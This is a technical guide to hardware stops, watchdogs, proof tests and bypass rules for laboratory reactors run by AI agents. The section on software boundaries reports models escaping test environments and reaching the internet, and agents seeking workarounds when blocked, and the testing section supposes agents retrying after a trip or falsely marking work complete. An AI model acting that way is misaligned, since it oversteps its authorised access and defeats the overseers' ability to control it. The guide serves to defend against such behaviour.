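A language-model agent is a poor source of heartbeats because it works in turns, with long silences between them. The chromatography agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* gets a new turn only when results arrive, and each measurement takes about seven minutes. A watchdog that tolerated a seven-minute silence would let the reactor's heater deliver 210 kJ, enough to warm the liquid by 210 kelvin if it did not boil or decompose first. In that laboratory, a service on the instrument's computer sends the heartbeats.

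The agent could write a script that sends a heartbeat every second, but the script might keep running after the agent stopped. A person would be no better as the source of the heartbeat. During the chromatography campaign, the researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 samples.

Commands that expire unless renewed are a better way to handle a silent agent. Instead of "heat to 80 °C", the agent sends "heat to 80 °C for the next 25 minutes". The local controller counts down on its own clock and keeps sending the watchdog a heartbeat every second. If the agent doesn't renew the command in time, the controller turns off the heater and dosing pump and leaves the cooling and stirring as the safe state requires. The agent takes a turn every seven minutes, so a 25-minute limit lets it miss two turns in a row.

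The details need some care:

- A dosing command should give a fixed amount, such as 2 ml, so that it ends by itself.
- An expired command should lead to the safe state, because going back to the previous setting might turn the heater on again.
- Each command should carry the time at which the agent sent it, so that the controller can reject one that spent an hour in a queue.
- A renewal should come from an agent that has just read the reactor's state, since an automatic renewal script would have the same flaw as a heartbeat script.
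- Only the client that sent a command should be able to renew it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* notes that resource isolation alone does not stop two legitimate clients from commanding one instrument at the same time.

Expiry times also help where the agent and the controller exchange files. In the system in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, the two programs communicate this way, so either can crash and restart during a campaign without losing information. On a hazardous instrument, each request file should include an expiry time, or a restarted controller might carry out a request that no longer makes sense.

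Some instruments have a similar function built in. On IKA's RCT 5 hot plate, a computer can start a watchdog by sending a command, which it must then repeat within a set time of 20 to 1,500 seconds. If it doesn't, the first of two modes switches off heating and stirring. The second changes the temperature and stirring speed to preset values, so it suits a reaction that needs stirring. The watchdog is off until a computer starts it, and a command can turn it off in the second mode, so an agent should not be able to send commands directly to the plate. Even at the 20-second minimum, the example reactor could warm by 10 kelvin before the plate responded.

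### The spacecraft command-loss timer

Spacecraft use a similar method, a software timer called a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever the craft receives a command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the craft's software treats contact as lost. It then tries to restore contact, for instance by switching to a backup radio, puts the craft into a safe state, or does both. The timer often runs for days, because long silences are normal and nobody can visit the craft to repair it. A reactor needs a much shorter limit, and it should reach its safe state before anyone tries to restore contact.

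Both methods rely on software, which can freeze with the rest of the system. Ganssle describes how this ended the mission of Clementine, a spacecraft that had spent two months mapping the Moon. Its designers had written a software timeout to stop the thrusters from firing for too long. On 7 May 1994, the onboard processor apparently locked up and turned on at least one thruster, and the timeout failed because the software had hung.

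For 20 minutes, controllers on Earth sent software resets, with no effect. A hardware reset finally closed the valves, but by then the craft had almost no fuel and was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute. It never made its planned visit to an asteroid. The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the project had left it unused over the lead software designer's objections. The software team later said that a simple watchdog might not have caught this fault.

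The reactor therefore needs both timers, the expiring command in case the agent stops communicating while the controller is working, and the hardware watchdog in case the controller freezes before it can act on the expiry.

### Setting the timeout

The timeout has to be longer than the normal variation between heartbeats, or the watchdog will trip for no reason. It also has to be short enough that the equipment can stop before any harm occurs:

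longest normal gap < timeout ≤ process safety time − stopping time.

For a non-critical device, Koopman suggests a timeout of twice the loop's period. A safety-critical device needs a fuller analysis.

On the reactor, it makes sense to stop the heating before the liquid reaches the 105 °C trip point, which already allows for the heat left in the plate. From 80 °C, the liquid takes 50 seconds to reach that point, and the contactors need about 0.1 seconds of that time. If the agent may work at 95 °C, only 20 seconds remain, so the timeout has to be short enough for the hottest permitted starting temperature.

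Suppose the controller sends one heartbeat a second, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting lost. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year. If the watchdog trips after two misses in a row, the expected number of spurious trips a year is

31.5 million × 0.001² ≈ 31.

After three misses, it is

31.5 million × 0.001³ ≈ 0.03,

or about one in 32 years. To trip on the third miss, the timeout can be 3.5 seconds, which leaves half a second for normal variation. In that time the heater warms the liquid by less than 2 kelvin, and the heat left in the plate adds about 10 more. A freeze at 80 °C therefore ends at about 92 °C.

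This estimate fails if heartbeats are lost in bursts. A computer may pause for several seconds to install an update, or a network switch may restart, and every heartbeat in that period is late or missing. Suppose the average loss is still 0.1%, but after one lost heartbeat the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. The average burst is then two heartbeats long, so about 15,800 bursts begin each year, and a quarter of them last three heartbeats or more.

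| Misses before a trip | Timeout | Warming at full power before the trip | Spurious trips a year, independent losses | Spurious trips a year, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 s | 1.25 kelvin | 31 | 7,900 |
| 3 | 3.5 s | 1.75 kelvin | 0.03 | 3,900 |
| 15 | 15.5 s | 7.75 kelvin | Practically none | 1 |

At the same average loss rate, the bursts cause more than 100,000 times as many trips after three misses. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for setting the timeout. It is better to record the arrival time of every heartbeat for a few weeks of normal work, including updates and backups, and look at the longest gaps.

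The reactor can tolerate a timeout of 15.5 seconds, even from 95 °C, but that is too long for faster equipment. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels nearly 8 metres in that time, so it needs a watchdog in its own controller with a timeout of a fraction of a second.

Preventing the bursts is usually better than allowing for them. A small dedicated controller beside the reactor, wired to the watchdog, avoids both the network and the office computer's updates. A network can also trip a windowed watchdog, because a delayed heartbeat may arrive just before the next one, which then counts as too early.

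A spurious trip is still worth investigating. Ganssle describes a product whose users complained only that it had become slow. Its processor was crashing up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog restarted it each time without any visible sign.

### A working controller with a wrong instruction

Any watchdog checks only that the controller is working, so it does not trip when the controller correctly carries out a dangerous instruction.

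Suppose the agent asks for 130 °C, and the software accepts this because its upper limit was set for an earlier liquid that was stable to 150 °C. Every second, the controller reads its thermometer, finds that the liquid is below the target, turns on the heater, checks that current is flowing and sends a heartbeat, as designed. A question-and-answer watchdog would receive a correct answer every time, so it would not trip even as the liquid reached 105 °C after 50 seconds and kept heating toward decomposition.

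The limit interlock covers this case because it measures the liquid's temperature. Its probe lags by about 10 seconds, so it reads 105 °C roughly a minute after heating begins, and the limiter then opens the contactors.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as a "fallible operator". It also recommends limiting movement, exposure and command rate in the firmware or control system wherever possible, but notes that these limits do not replace safety interlocks at the instrument. A watchdog doesn't replace them either. If the budget allows only one hardware stop on the reactor's heater, it should be the limit interlock, because that also acts when the controller freezes, though later than a watchdog would.

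### When the network fails

The control loop and its watchdog should both run beside the reactor, because many agents run on a distant server and a network outage can cut them off. With a local loop, the controller holds the temperature during an outage, the watchdog keeps receiving heartbeats, and the agent's last command expires within 25 minutes. If the loop runs on the distant server, an outage stops the heartbeats and trips the watchdog within seconds. That is safe for the heater, but every brief interruption ruins an experiment, and the laboratory may be tempted to lengthen the timeout until it no longer protects anything.

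An outage also cuts off anyone watching remotely and any "abort" button on a web page. The laboratory can't send an alarm over a broken connection, so the alarm has to come from outside. If the laboratory normally sends a message every few minutes to a separate service, that service can phone someone when the messages stop.

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an agent-run instrument for watching fruit flies develop, suggests an external heartbeat of this kind as one of three default safeguards. The other two are a fixed program that keeps the critical measurement going without the agent, and a person who can reach the instrument and unplug it. On the reactor, the plug should power only the heater and dosing pump, since the cooling may still have to run.

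When the connection returns, the agent's record may still show the reactor at 80 °C with the pump running. The controller should discard any commands that expired during the outage and refuse new ones until the agent has read the current temperature, the amount of reagent added and the reason for any stop.

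## Keeping the stop independent of the AI and its software

The example reactor now has a limit interlock against bad instructions and a watchdog against a frozen controller. Either can still fail if it relies on something also used by the software it guards against, such as a thermometer, a cable or a file containing a wrong number. A stop is independent of the agent if neither the agent's actions nor any single fault in the equipment the agent uses can keep the stop from tripping.

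A stop button's label doesn't show whether it works independently of the software. The laboratory in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has a software control called E-STOP, which revokes the agent's permission to run experiments, blocks further submissions and freezes the campaign until someone releases it. It does not interrupt an injection that the instrument already controls. That may be acceptable for a chromatograph, but a similar button on the reactor would leave the heater following its last accepted command.

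### The independence checklist

| Requirement | Reason | A check on the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| The stop has its own sensor | One wrong reading would mislead the controller and the stop together | Unplug the controller's thermometer; the limiter's reading should not change |
| The stop has its own power supply | One electrical fault could damage the controller and the stop together | Switch off the controller's supply; the limiter should still show a temperature |
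| No network route leads from the agent's computers to the stop | The agent, or an intruder using its account, could disable the stop | Follow every cable from the stop to its other end |
| Nobody can change the limit remotely | One bad command could raise it | Search the manual for a command that sets the limit |
| A reset needs a person at the reactor | Software could restart the heater before anyone finds the cause | Trip the stop, then send every start command; the heater should stay off |
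| Status goes out and no commands come in | The agent needs to see a trip but should not be able to clear it | Confirm that the status wire ends at an input on the controller |

Network routes between the AI and the stop are easy to overlook. A technician may leave a programming cable plugged into the limiter, or use a Wi-Fi smart plug as the final element. The laptop that configures the stop may also run the agent.

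Putting the instruments on a private network does not make the stop independent of the agent. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends running the agent's application on a computer with direct access to the instrument controls, usually on an isolated private network. The isolation helps keep outsiders out, but the agent runs inside that network. The stop therefore needs a separate network or, preferably, no network connection at all.

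A spare contact on the safety relay can report the relay's status to the controller. The contact changes position when the relay trips, and the controller reads the change as a voltage on one of its inputs. The controller cannot move the relay through this connection.

Software can also offer read-only access. This is a useful safeguard against mistakes, but the guarantee is weaker because it relies on the software enforcing the restrictions correctly. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a "safe mode" in which the agent can query instruments and read databases but change nothing. In "unsafe mode" the agent can also run code, and a person has to approve each such action in a dialog box.

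The agent should see the trip because it may otherwise misread the result. If the reactor stops warming for no visible reason, the agent might ask for more heat, much as the microscope agent commanded longer moves when its motor jammed. An agent that knows about the trip can save its data and call someone.

A reset should require more than a password. In *La Agente Óptima*, the software blocks certain actions, such as taking the platform out of service, unless the caller has an operator's access key. But the key is just text, and an agent might find it in a configuration file. A press of a button beside the reactor is better evidence that a person is there, provided no robot arm can reach the button.

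The same laboratory's software also shows why a recovery program should not double as a safety stop. When the recovery program cannot determine whether a campaign is still running, it reports "unknown" and leaves the campaign alone, because its designers consider destroying a live experiment far worse than a late diagnosis. That is sensible for protecting experiments, but a safety stop has to trip when it loses its reading.

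Stopping the equipment should be much easier than restarting it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, argues that the law should require a clearly marked manual control on physical equipment that an AI agent runs. Anyone present could use it to trigger a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. In a laboratory, this would let a visitor who smells solvent stop the equipment.

### Why software boundaries are a weak last defence

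In 2026, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain its models, and a mistake let models reach the internet when they had been told they had no access. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

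A laboratory's software permissions can fail because of a wrong setting, which careful checking may catch, or an unknown flaw, which nobody can check for. The limiter on the reactor avoids both problems because it has no account, no permissions and no connection that accepts commands.

Anthropic also warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the intended way is blocked. If a trip cuts power to the heater before the experiment is finished, a laboratory agent might try a second heater on the same bench. A stop should therefore cut power to every device that could heat the vessel.

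These incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary laboratory agent would do such a thing, because Anthropic's models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, in tests that reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. None of the incidents in Anthropic's report involved a laboratory interlock, and there appears to be no public report of an agent defeating one. That is only mildly reassuring, because agents have not been running hazardous equipment for long.

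Government agencies see a similar risk in industry. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in the computer systems that run physical processes and lists bypasses of safety processes among the significant risks.

### Hard-wired circuits and programmable safety controllers

The wiring between relays and switches determines what trips the stop in a hard-wired circuit, while a program determines it in a safety PLC, the programmable controller described earlier. Either can be separate from the agent, but they have different strengths.

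| | Hard-wired circuit | Programmable safety controller |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | A change means new wiring | An engineer can edit the program, but then has to test it again |
| Diagnostics | Usually a few lamps or contacts | Can record which input caused a trip, and when |
| Cost | Low for a few inputs, but rises quickly as wiring multiplies | Higher at first, often lower for a large installation |
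| Exposure to attack | An attacker has to reach the wires | An attacker who can load a program can change what trips the stop |

Particle accelerators, which need interlocks to keep people away from radiation, have long used both relays and programmable controllers. Parry (1993), in *Programmable Electronic Safety Systems*, credits relays with high reliability and notes that relay systems are typically simple to design and test. They become unwieldy as they grow. *Programmable controllers replace relays in MFTF-B personnel-safety interlocks* describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory planned to replace more than 2,000 relay functions with two controllers, which also sent interlock status to screens in the control room.

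More recently, Arnold, Birkhan and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt replaced a hardware-based interlock with a programmable one because the old system was outdated and they could not expand it.

Control Engineering's *Benefits of Software-based Safety vs. Hardwired Systems* gives two examples in which programmable safety saves 17%, which is $43,000 in one and $289,000 in the other. Those savings imply projects of about $250,000 and $1.7 million, so they have little bearing on one small reactor. The article argues for programmable safety and counts quick changes to the logic as an advantage, but easy changes are also a weakness in a stop that has to withstand an AI agent.

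They also save less time than they seem to, because someone has to check the program again after each change. Rathjen (2025), describing personnel interlocks at the German accelerator centre DESY, lists questions for that review, including whether the program carries out the whole safety function, whether its logic is correct and whether its time settings are suitable. At a large facility, the tests after a change can take days.

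A laboratory can also combine a stand-alone safety relay for the stop with an ordinary programmable controller for running the machine, as DigiKey's *Safety Relay or Safety PLC?* suggests. DigiKey sells such parts, but the arrangement suits the reactor, which has few inputs and a limit that rarely changes. The ordinary controller can record the trips, which makes up for the relay's poor diagnostics.

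For severe hazards, the stop itself can use both a programmable logic controller (PLC) and hard-wired relays. According to Ladzinski (2018), the access safety system of the Large Hadron Collider has one channel that runs through a Siemens PLC and another that is a hard-wired relay loop. The system prevents the beam from running when people have access, and prevents access when the beam is on. A programming error in the PLC would not affect the relay loop.

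### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery. These controllers were separate from the plant's normal controls and were designed to shut the process down when conditions became unsafe. Researchers named the attackers' software Triton.

The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the US indictment, which alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and his co-conspirators hacked the refinery's systems between May and September 2017. They allegedly designed Triton to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. No verdict has confirmed these allegations.

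The attack failed because it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the attackers tried to reprogram the controller's firmware, and that the controller began a safe shutdown when a check of its code failed. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* adds that investigators came in only after the second shutdown.

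Fail-safe design saved the plant because the controller stopped when it detected a fault in its own code. The plant was also lucky that the altered code failed the check. If it had passed, the refinery could have kept running with a safety system that would not trip, and the staff might not have found out until the next real emergency.

A dedicated safety controller is therefore not independent if an attacker can reach it over a network. The people behind Triton had to break into the refinery's systems, but a laboratory agent starts with legitimate access to the instrument network. A laboratory that uses a safety PLC should keep it off that network and connect the programming cable only while changing the program. If the controller has a key switch that blocks changes, the laboratory should lock it and remove the key.

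The delay before the investigation also matters because the first shutdown, like the blown fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago, was a sign of a serious problem that nobody had yet identified. A laboratory should treat an unexplained trip as possible evidence that something has interfered with the stop.

### How separate protections fail together

In a common-cause failure, one event disables two supposedly separate protections. Such failures can make two layers little better than one, so looking for them is worthwhile before adding a third layer.

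A shared sensor is the most obvious way for the controller and limiter to fail together, and the separate probe and clamp on the reactor prevent this. A shared power supply is less obvious because its most common failure is harmless. If the supply dies, the contactors open and the heater turns off. But if its voltage rises far above normal, it may damage both the controller and the limiter, possibly leaving them stuck on. The same could happen if the limiter runs on a programmable bench supply and the agent sets the wrong voltage. A small fixed-voltage supply used only for the stop avoids both problems.

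Calibration can link two sensors that share no wires. Suppose a technician adjusts the controller's thermometer and the limiter's probe to match the same reference thermometer, which reads 6 kelvin low. The limiter's trip point is 103 °C, so the liquid has to be 6 kelvin hotter than that before the limiter acts. Adding the 5 kelvin of sensor lag and the 10 kelvin from heat left in the plate gives a peak temperature of

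103 + 6 + 5 + 10 = 124 °C.

The liquid decomposes at 120 °C, so the stop trips as designed but does not prevent the harm. Comparing the two sensors would not reveal the error, because both give the same wrong reading, but testing them in boiling water at sea level would, since they would read about 94 °C instead of 100 °C.

Two identical devices can also share a design fault. If a firmware bug makes one limiter freeze after 200 days, a second limiter of the same model, switched on the same morning, will freeze at the same time. Using two different models, or two different technologies as at the Large Hadron Collider, makes a simultaneous failure much less likely.

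#### When the agent supplies the numbers

If a person or an AI agent writes both the control code and the safety limits and misunderstands a hazard, the same mistake will appear in both.

Suppose the agent prepares the reactor for the liquid that decomposes at 120 °C, but mistakenly uses the decomposition temperature recorded for an earlier liquid, 150 °C. It writes the control code and the technician's setup sheet from that figure. For the sheet, it subtracts the usual 17 kelvin for lag, stored heat and sensor error, which gives a trip point of 133 °C. The technician follows the sheet and turns the limiter's screw to 133 °C. No command can change that setting, and the limiter passes every item on the checklist, but the liquid will decompose before the limiter trips.

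To keep the trip point independent of the agent, the person who calculates it should start from the original data on the liquid, without seeing the agent's figure, and compare the two figures afterwards. Any difference needs an explanation before the heater is turned on.

Agents already help to produce such limits. With Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a user can describe a device by chatting with an agent, and the driver then generates a file that includes the safety limits it will enforce. This is quick and may capture knowledge that would otherwise go unrecorded. But a misunderstanding in the conversation could end up in both the limits and the code the agent later writes. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement does not detail how the standard protects the integrity of drivers.

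Some laboratories restrict what code the agent can write. In Ren and colleagues' PUDA system, the agent can choose commands and settings during normal operation, but it cannot rewrite the low-level device code during an experiment, which prevents hurried changes. People review that code beforehand, though they may miss an error in a driver that an agent wrote earlier.

The agent may still draft drivers, because a good hardware stop has to work even when the driver is faulty. It should not write the safety controller's program or choose the trip point. It also should not be the only author of the test that checks them, since a test based on 150 °C would pass a limiter set to 133 °C.

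### The case against extra hardware

Separate sensors, power supplies and relays cost money, and each can age and break. Cyterski and Chin, in *Personnel Protection System Upgrade for the LCLS Electron Beam Linac*, describe a 50-year-old relay system at SLAC as a substantial risk to the facility's ability to operate reliably. People may also trust a stop too much and neglect other precautions.

The objection about cost is right for small hazards. A laboratory doesn't need a duplicated circuit to protect a glass door it can afford to replace. In the reactor, though, a false high reading from a single sensor would ruin one batch every five years, while the heater would otherwise start a fire about once every two years.

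Most faults in a well-designed stop make it trip. Parry calls these failures overt because the fail-safe action makes them visible. They interrupt research but don't start fires. Hidden failures are more serious, and finding them requires regular testing. SLAC dealt with its ageing relays by installing new safety controllers, so it kept a dedicated safety system.

The concern that interlocks can create false confidence is harder to dismiss. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses Chemist Eye, a system that monitors laboratory workspaces, and warns that a monitor does not make equipment safe if it misses a hazard. The same applies to an interlock that fails to detect a hazard.

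Overconfidence can do only limited damage when the stop covers the hazard. By the earlier calculation, if a stop fails dangerously once in 25 years and the laboratory repairs it after any fire, there will be at most one heater fire in 25 years on average, however careless people become about the agent's commands.

No such limit applies to hazards that the stop does not cover. If people see an over-temperature interlock and no longer worry about unreacted reagent, the reactor may become more dangerous than it was without the interlock. Labelling the stop with what it does and does not do can reduce this risk, for example "Cuts heater and dosing pump at 103 °C. Does not stop a runaway reaction."

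## Testing the stop and managing resets and bypasses

When the stop has a hidden fault, the limiter shows a sensible temperature and the heater works normally, but the stop would fail if the reactor overheated. Periodic proof tests are meant to reveal such faults, and the time between them affects the stop's reliability as much as the quality of its parts does.

### From failure rate to PFD

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between proof tests. Just after a thorough test, the chance that the stop is broken is zero. At a later time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt while that product is small. The chance therefore rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to λT, and its average over the interval is half the final value:

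PFD = λT ÷ 2.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the same result for a single channel, which is one complete chain from sensor to final element.

Suppose one channel on the reactor (a probe, a limiter, a safety relay and a contactor) has 2 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, or one in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give

PFD = 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088.

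Testing every three years gives 0.026, which misses the reactor's requirement of 0.02 or lower. The same hardware passes with yearly tests. The longest interval that meets the requirement is about 27 months.

A single laboratory can hardly measure λ on its own. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with almost the same failure rate would go about 56 yearly intervals before its first hidden failure. In an installation with 25 such components, testing would find a failure about every second year. Ten clean tests in a row on one reactor are therefore a poor reason to test less often. Pooling results with other owners of the same limiter would be more informative.

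### Adding a second channel

If either of two channels can turn off the heater, the stop fails only when both are broken. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)² ÷ 3 over the interval. This average is a little more than the square of the single-channel PFD because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the interval.

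Real channels share some causes of failure, such as a wrong calibration or a flooded cabinet. If β is the fraction of failures that disable both at once, Ye's formula becomes

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2.

The table uses yearly tests and, for the shared cases, a β of 10%.

| Arrangement | PFD |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 |
| Two fully independent channels | 0.0001 |
| Two channels that share 10% of failures | 0.00096 |
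| Three channels that share 10% of failures | 0.00088 |

If the two channels share one failure in ten (β = 10%), their combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) is nearly ten times higher than if they were fully independent. A third channel of the same kind hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. Reducing β to 5%, for example by using a different model of limiter, lowers the PFD of two channels to about 0.0005. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides β values and equipment checklists based on operating experience, but it covers the petroleum industry. For a home-built laboratory stop, 10% is only an assumption.

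If the laboratory tests each channel once a year, staggers the two tests by six months, and checks the other channel whenever it finds a fault, a shared failure stays hidden for about three months on average instead of six. This also lowers the PFD to about 0.0005 without new hardware.

### Twenty demands a year

Suppose the agent pushes the temperature towards the limit so often that it causes 20 demands a year on a single channel. Demands then come about every 18 days, and the yearly test finds a hidden fault before the next demand only about one time in 20. As in the earlier example with 100 demands a year, the fire rate therefore approaches the rate at which the stop breaks, here 0.0175 a year. The enclosure contains nine fires in ten, so 0.00175 fires a year reach the room, which is above the target of 0.001.

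Monthly tests would find about half of the faults in time and reduce the figure to 0.0009, which barely meets the target. A second channel that shares 10% of its failures with the first would bring the figure to about 0.0002.

Finding out why there are so many demands may take even less effort. According to AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, such safeguards are typically meant to face a real demand less than once a year, and more frequent activation may point to a problem in the process design. On the reactor, the remedy may be as simple as lowering the temperature ceiling in the agent's software.

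### A proof test from probe to heater

The test should start with real heat at the probe and end with a measurement at the heater. The procedure below is for the reactor with a trip point of 103 °C. Someone qualified to work on mains circuits should take the electrical measurements.

1. Lock the agent out, fill the vessel with water and turn on the heater, so that the contactors carry their normal current.
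2. Move the limiter's probe into a heated metal block beside a reference thermometer. Do this before cleaning or adjusting anything, because an adjustment could hide a trip point that has drifted.
3. Warm the block slowly and note the temperature at which the limiter trips. It passes between 101 and 105 °C, the range that the earlier calculation allowed for error.
4. Measure the voltage at the heater's outlet, which should be zero. Then isolate the supply and check each contactor separately for an open gap, since one good contactor can hide a welded one.
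5. Check that the dosing pump has stopped and that the coolant pump and stirrer are still running.
6. Let the block cool, then send a start command from the controller. The heater should stay off until someone presses the reset button.
7. Return the probe to its clamp, check its depth in the liquid, and ask a second person to confirm that the limit is correct and no temporary wires remain.

Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* includes a comparison with earlier results in the test procedure, which can reveal a problem before the stop fails. If the limiter passed three successive annual tests but tripped at 101.5 °C, then 102.8 °C, then 104.1 °C, it will probably fail the next one.

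Robot enclosures need an extra check if several doors share one circuit. SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail* warns that faults can mask each other when two-channel door switches are wired in series. Suppose one of the two contacts on door A is stuck closed. When someone opens that door, the safety relay detects a change in only one channel and will not reset. If someone then opens and closes door B, both channels change together and the relay may reset, although door A is still faulty. The tester should therefore open each door alone and try to reset the relay before touching the next one.

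### Why pressing a test button covers less

Many limiters have a test button that imitates an over-temperature signal inside the electronics. Pressing it tests the relay and contactors, but not whether the probe is in the liquid and reading correctly or whether the limit is right.

Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for such partial tests. If the test finds a fraction c of the hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until the laboratory replaces the stop after a time L,

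PFD = cλT ÷ 2 + (1 − c)λL ÷ 2.

Suppose pressing the button reveals half of the hidden failures and the laboratory replaces the stop after ten years. Pressing it once a year gives a PFD of 0.048, more than twice the permitted 0.02. Pressing it every month only lowers the PFD to 0.044. A yearly test would have to reveal at least 86% of the hidden failures to meet the requirement.

Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it overly optimistic for many applications to assume that a proof test reveals every hidden failure, partly because creating a real process upset for the test can be dangerous. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* adds that testing some components would destroy them. A rupture disk on a laboratory reactor is one such component, so the laboratory has to replace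 it on a schedule instead.

### Injecting faults before the agent takes over

A proof test checks that the stop still works as designed. Before an agent first runs the equipment, the laboratory also needs to check that the design copes with the faults it is likely to meet, by causing them on purpose. (The next section covers faults that a Carnegie Mellon team induced.)

For the heating tests, a silicone oil with a flash point well above 200 °C can replace the reactor's liquid. About 0.67 kg of it has the same total heat capacity, 1 kJ per kelvin, so it warms at the same rate. Someone should stand beside the plug throughout.

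| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Suspend the heating loop with the heater on, and leave the rest of the program running | The watchdog trips within its timeout, and the heater stays off when the loop resumes |
| Lost network | Unplug the cable between the agent and the controller for 30 minutes | The controller holds the temperature until the agent's last command expires, then turns the heater off; an outside service phones someone |
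| Stuck heater | Put a wire across the heater's relay, so that the relay can't turn the heater off | The contactors cut the power, and the liquid stays below 120 °C |
| Failed sensor | Replace the controller's thermometer with a fixed resistor | The limiter trips, unless the controller notices first |
| Trip in mid-transfer | Press the emergency stop while the pump is dosing or the arm is carrying a vessel | The gripper holds, the flow stops, and the log shows how much liquid the pump delivered |
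| Agent that retries | Trip the stop during a task and leave the agent running for several hours | The heater stays off whatever the agent sends, and the agent reports the trip |

Suspending only the heating loop is a stricter test than switching off the whole computer, because it also exposes a heartbeat that comes from the wrong thread.

The stuck-heater test needs two runs. In the first, with a target of 80 °C, the watchdog should trip because the loop detects current after it has turned the heater off, so the limiter should not need to act. In the second, the tester sets the target to 130 °C, raising the software ceiling if necessary, so that the loop detects no fault and only the limiter can act. By the earlier calculation, the oil should peak at about 118 °C. A higher peak means the trip point is too high.

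For the sensor test, the tester can replace the probe with a 131-ohm resistor, which matches the resistance of a common type of platinum thermometer at 80 °C. If the tester then sets a target of 85 °C, the controller keeps heating because the reading never rises. If the same resistor were on the limiter's input, the limiter would accept the reading and never trip. Only a proof test with real heat can find a probe stuck at a plausible value.

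A trip during a transfer can leave the agent with a false record. If the agent asked for 2 ml and the pump stopped after 1.2 ml, the agent may log the full dose, or start again and add another 2 ml. A test with coloured water and a balance shows how much went into the vessel.

The retry test checks both the circuit and the agent. The tester should watch whether the agent turns to a second heater, marks the unfinished experiment as complete, or leaves a queue of heating commands that will run after the reset. Ten runs without such behaviour only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one run in four. The circuit does not depend on which model sends the commands, so a new model requires repeating the agent tests but not the contactor tests.

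### Who may reset a trip

*Trips and Interlocks*, guidance posted on an instrumentation forum, recommends that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. It also asks protection systems to indicate that a demand has occurred. On equipment run by an agent, a person should do every reset, and a few rules can fit on a card beside the button:

- Only the people named on the card may reset the stop, and they must be standing at the reactor.
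- They find the cause first. If they can't, the stop has to pass a proof test before anyone uses the heater again.
- They clear the agent's queued commands and estimate how much unreacted reagent is in the vessel.
- They write down the time, the temperature, the cause, what the agent was doing and who pressed the button.
- If the stop trips twice for the same reason, the experiment ends until someone has changed the equipment or the instructions.

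The agent can suggest a cause, but someone should check that suggestion against the equipment, because the microscope agent described earlier never identified its jammed motor. The record also gives the laboratory its own count of demands to use in the reliability calculation.

Under these rules, a trip at 2 am can halt work for the rest of the night. A button for resetting the stop from home could save those hours, but having a person look at the reactor is worth losing a night occasionally. With two probes that can each trip the stop, the earlier estimate was one spurious trip in two and a half years. If the laboratory loses a night every week, it should repair the stop instead of making it easier to reset.

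### When someone has to bypass the stop

To bypass the stop is to disable it deliberately. This is sometimes legitimate, for example when replacing a probe or starting a process whose normal starting condition would trip the stop.

AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) describes how a legitimate bypass led to a furnace fire at a Dutch refinery in August 2017. Flow through the furnace stopped while its burners kept firing. A low-flow interlock would have shut off the gas, but operators had bypassed it by hand. The tubes overheated and one ruptured, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned in the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of use for about a year.

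The company had recognised this hazard years earlier and programmed timers to end each bypass after five minutes of low flow, but it left the old manual switches in place. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they used those switches without following the company's bypass procedure. After the fire, technical staff found that five minutes was enough and changed all the untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

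The timers were useless because operators had an easier way to bypass the interlock. The company also seems to have waited until after the fire to determine whether five minutes was enough. A laboratory that sets a time limit should test it with the people who will have to work within it, then remove every other way of disabling the stop.

AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) treats a bypass as a change that raises the risk, so it needs authorisation, a safety review and interim protection. It also warns that a bypass without an accident can give people a false sense of security. For the reactor, the rules might be:

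| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may approve it? | A named person who is not waiting for the experiment's results, and never the agent |
| How long can it last? | A timer ends it after 30 minutes, and an extension needs a new approval |
| What replaces the stop? | A person at the reactor with a hand near the emergency stop, while the agent has no control |
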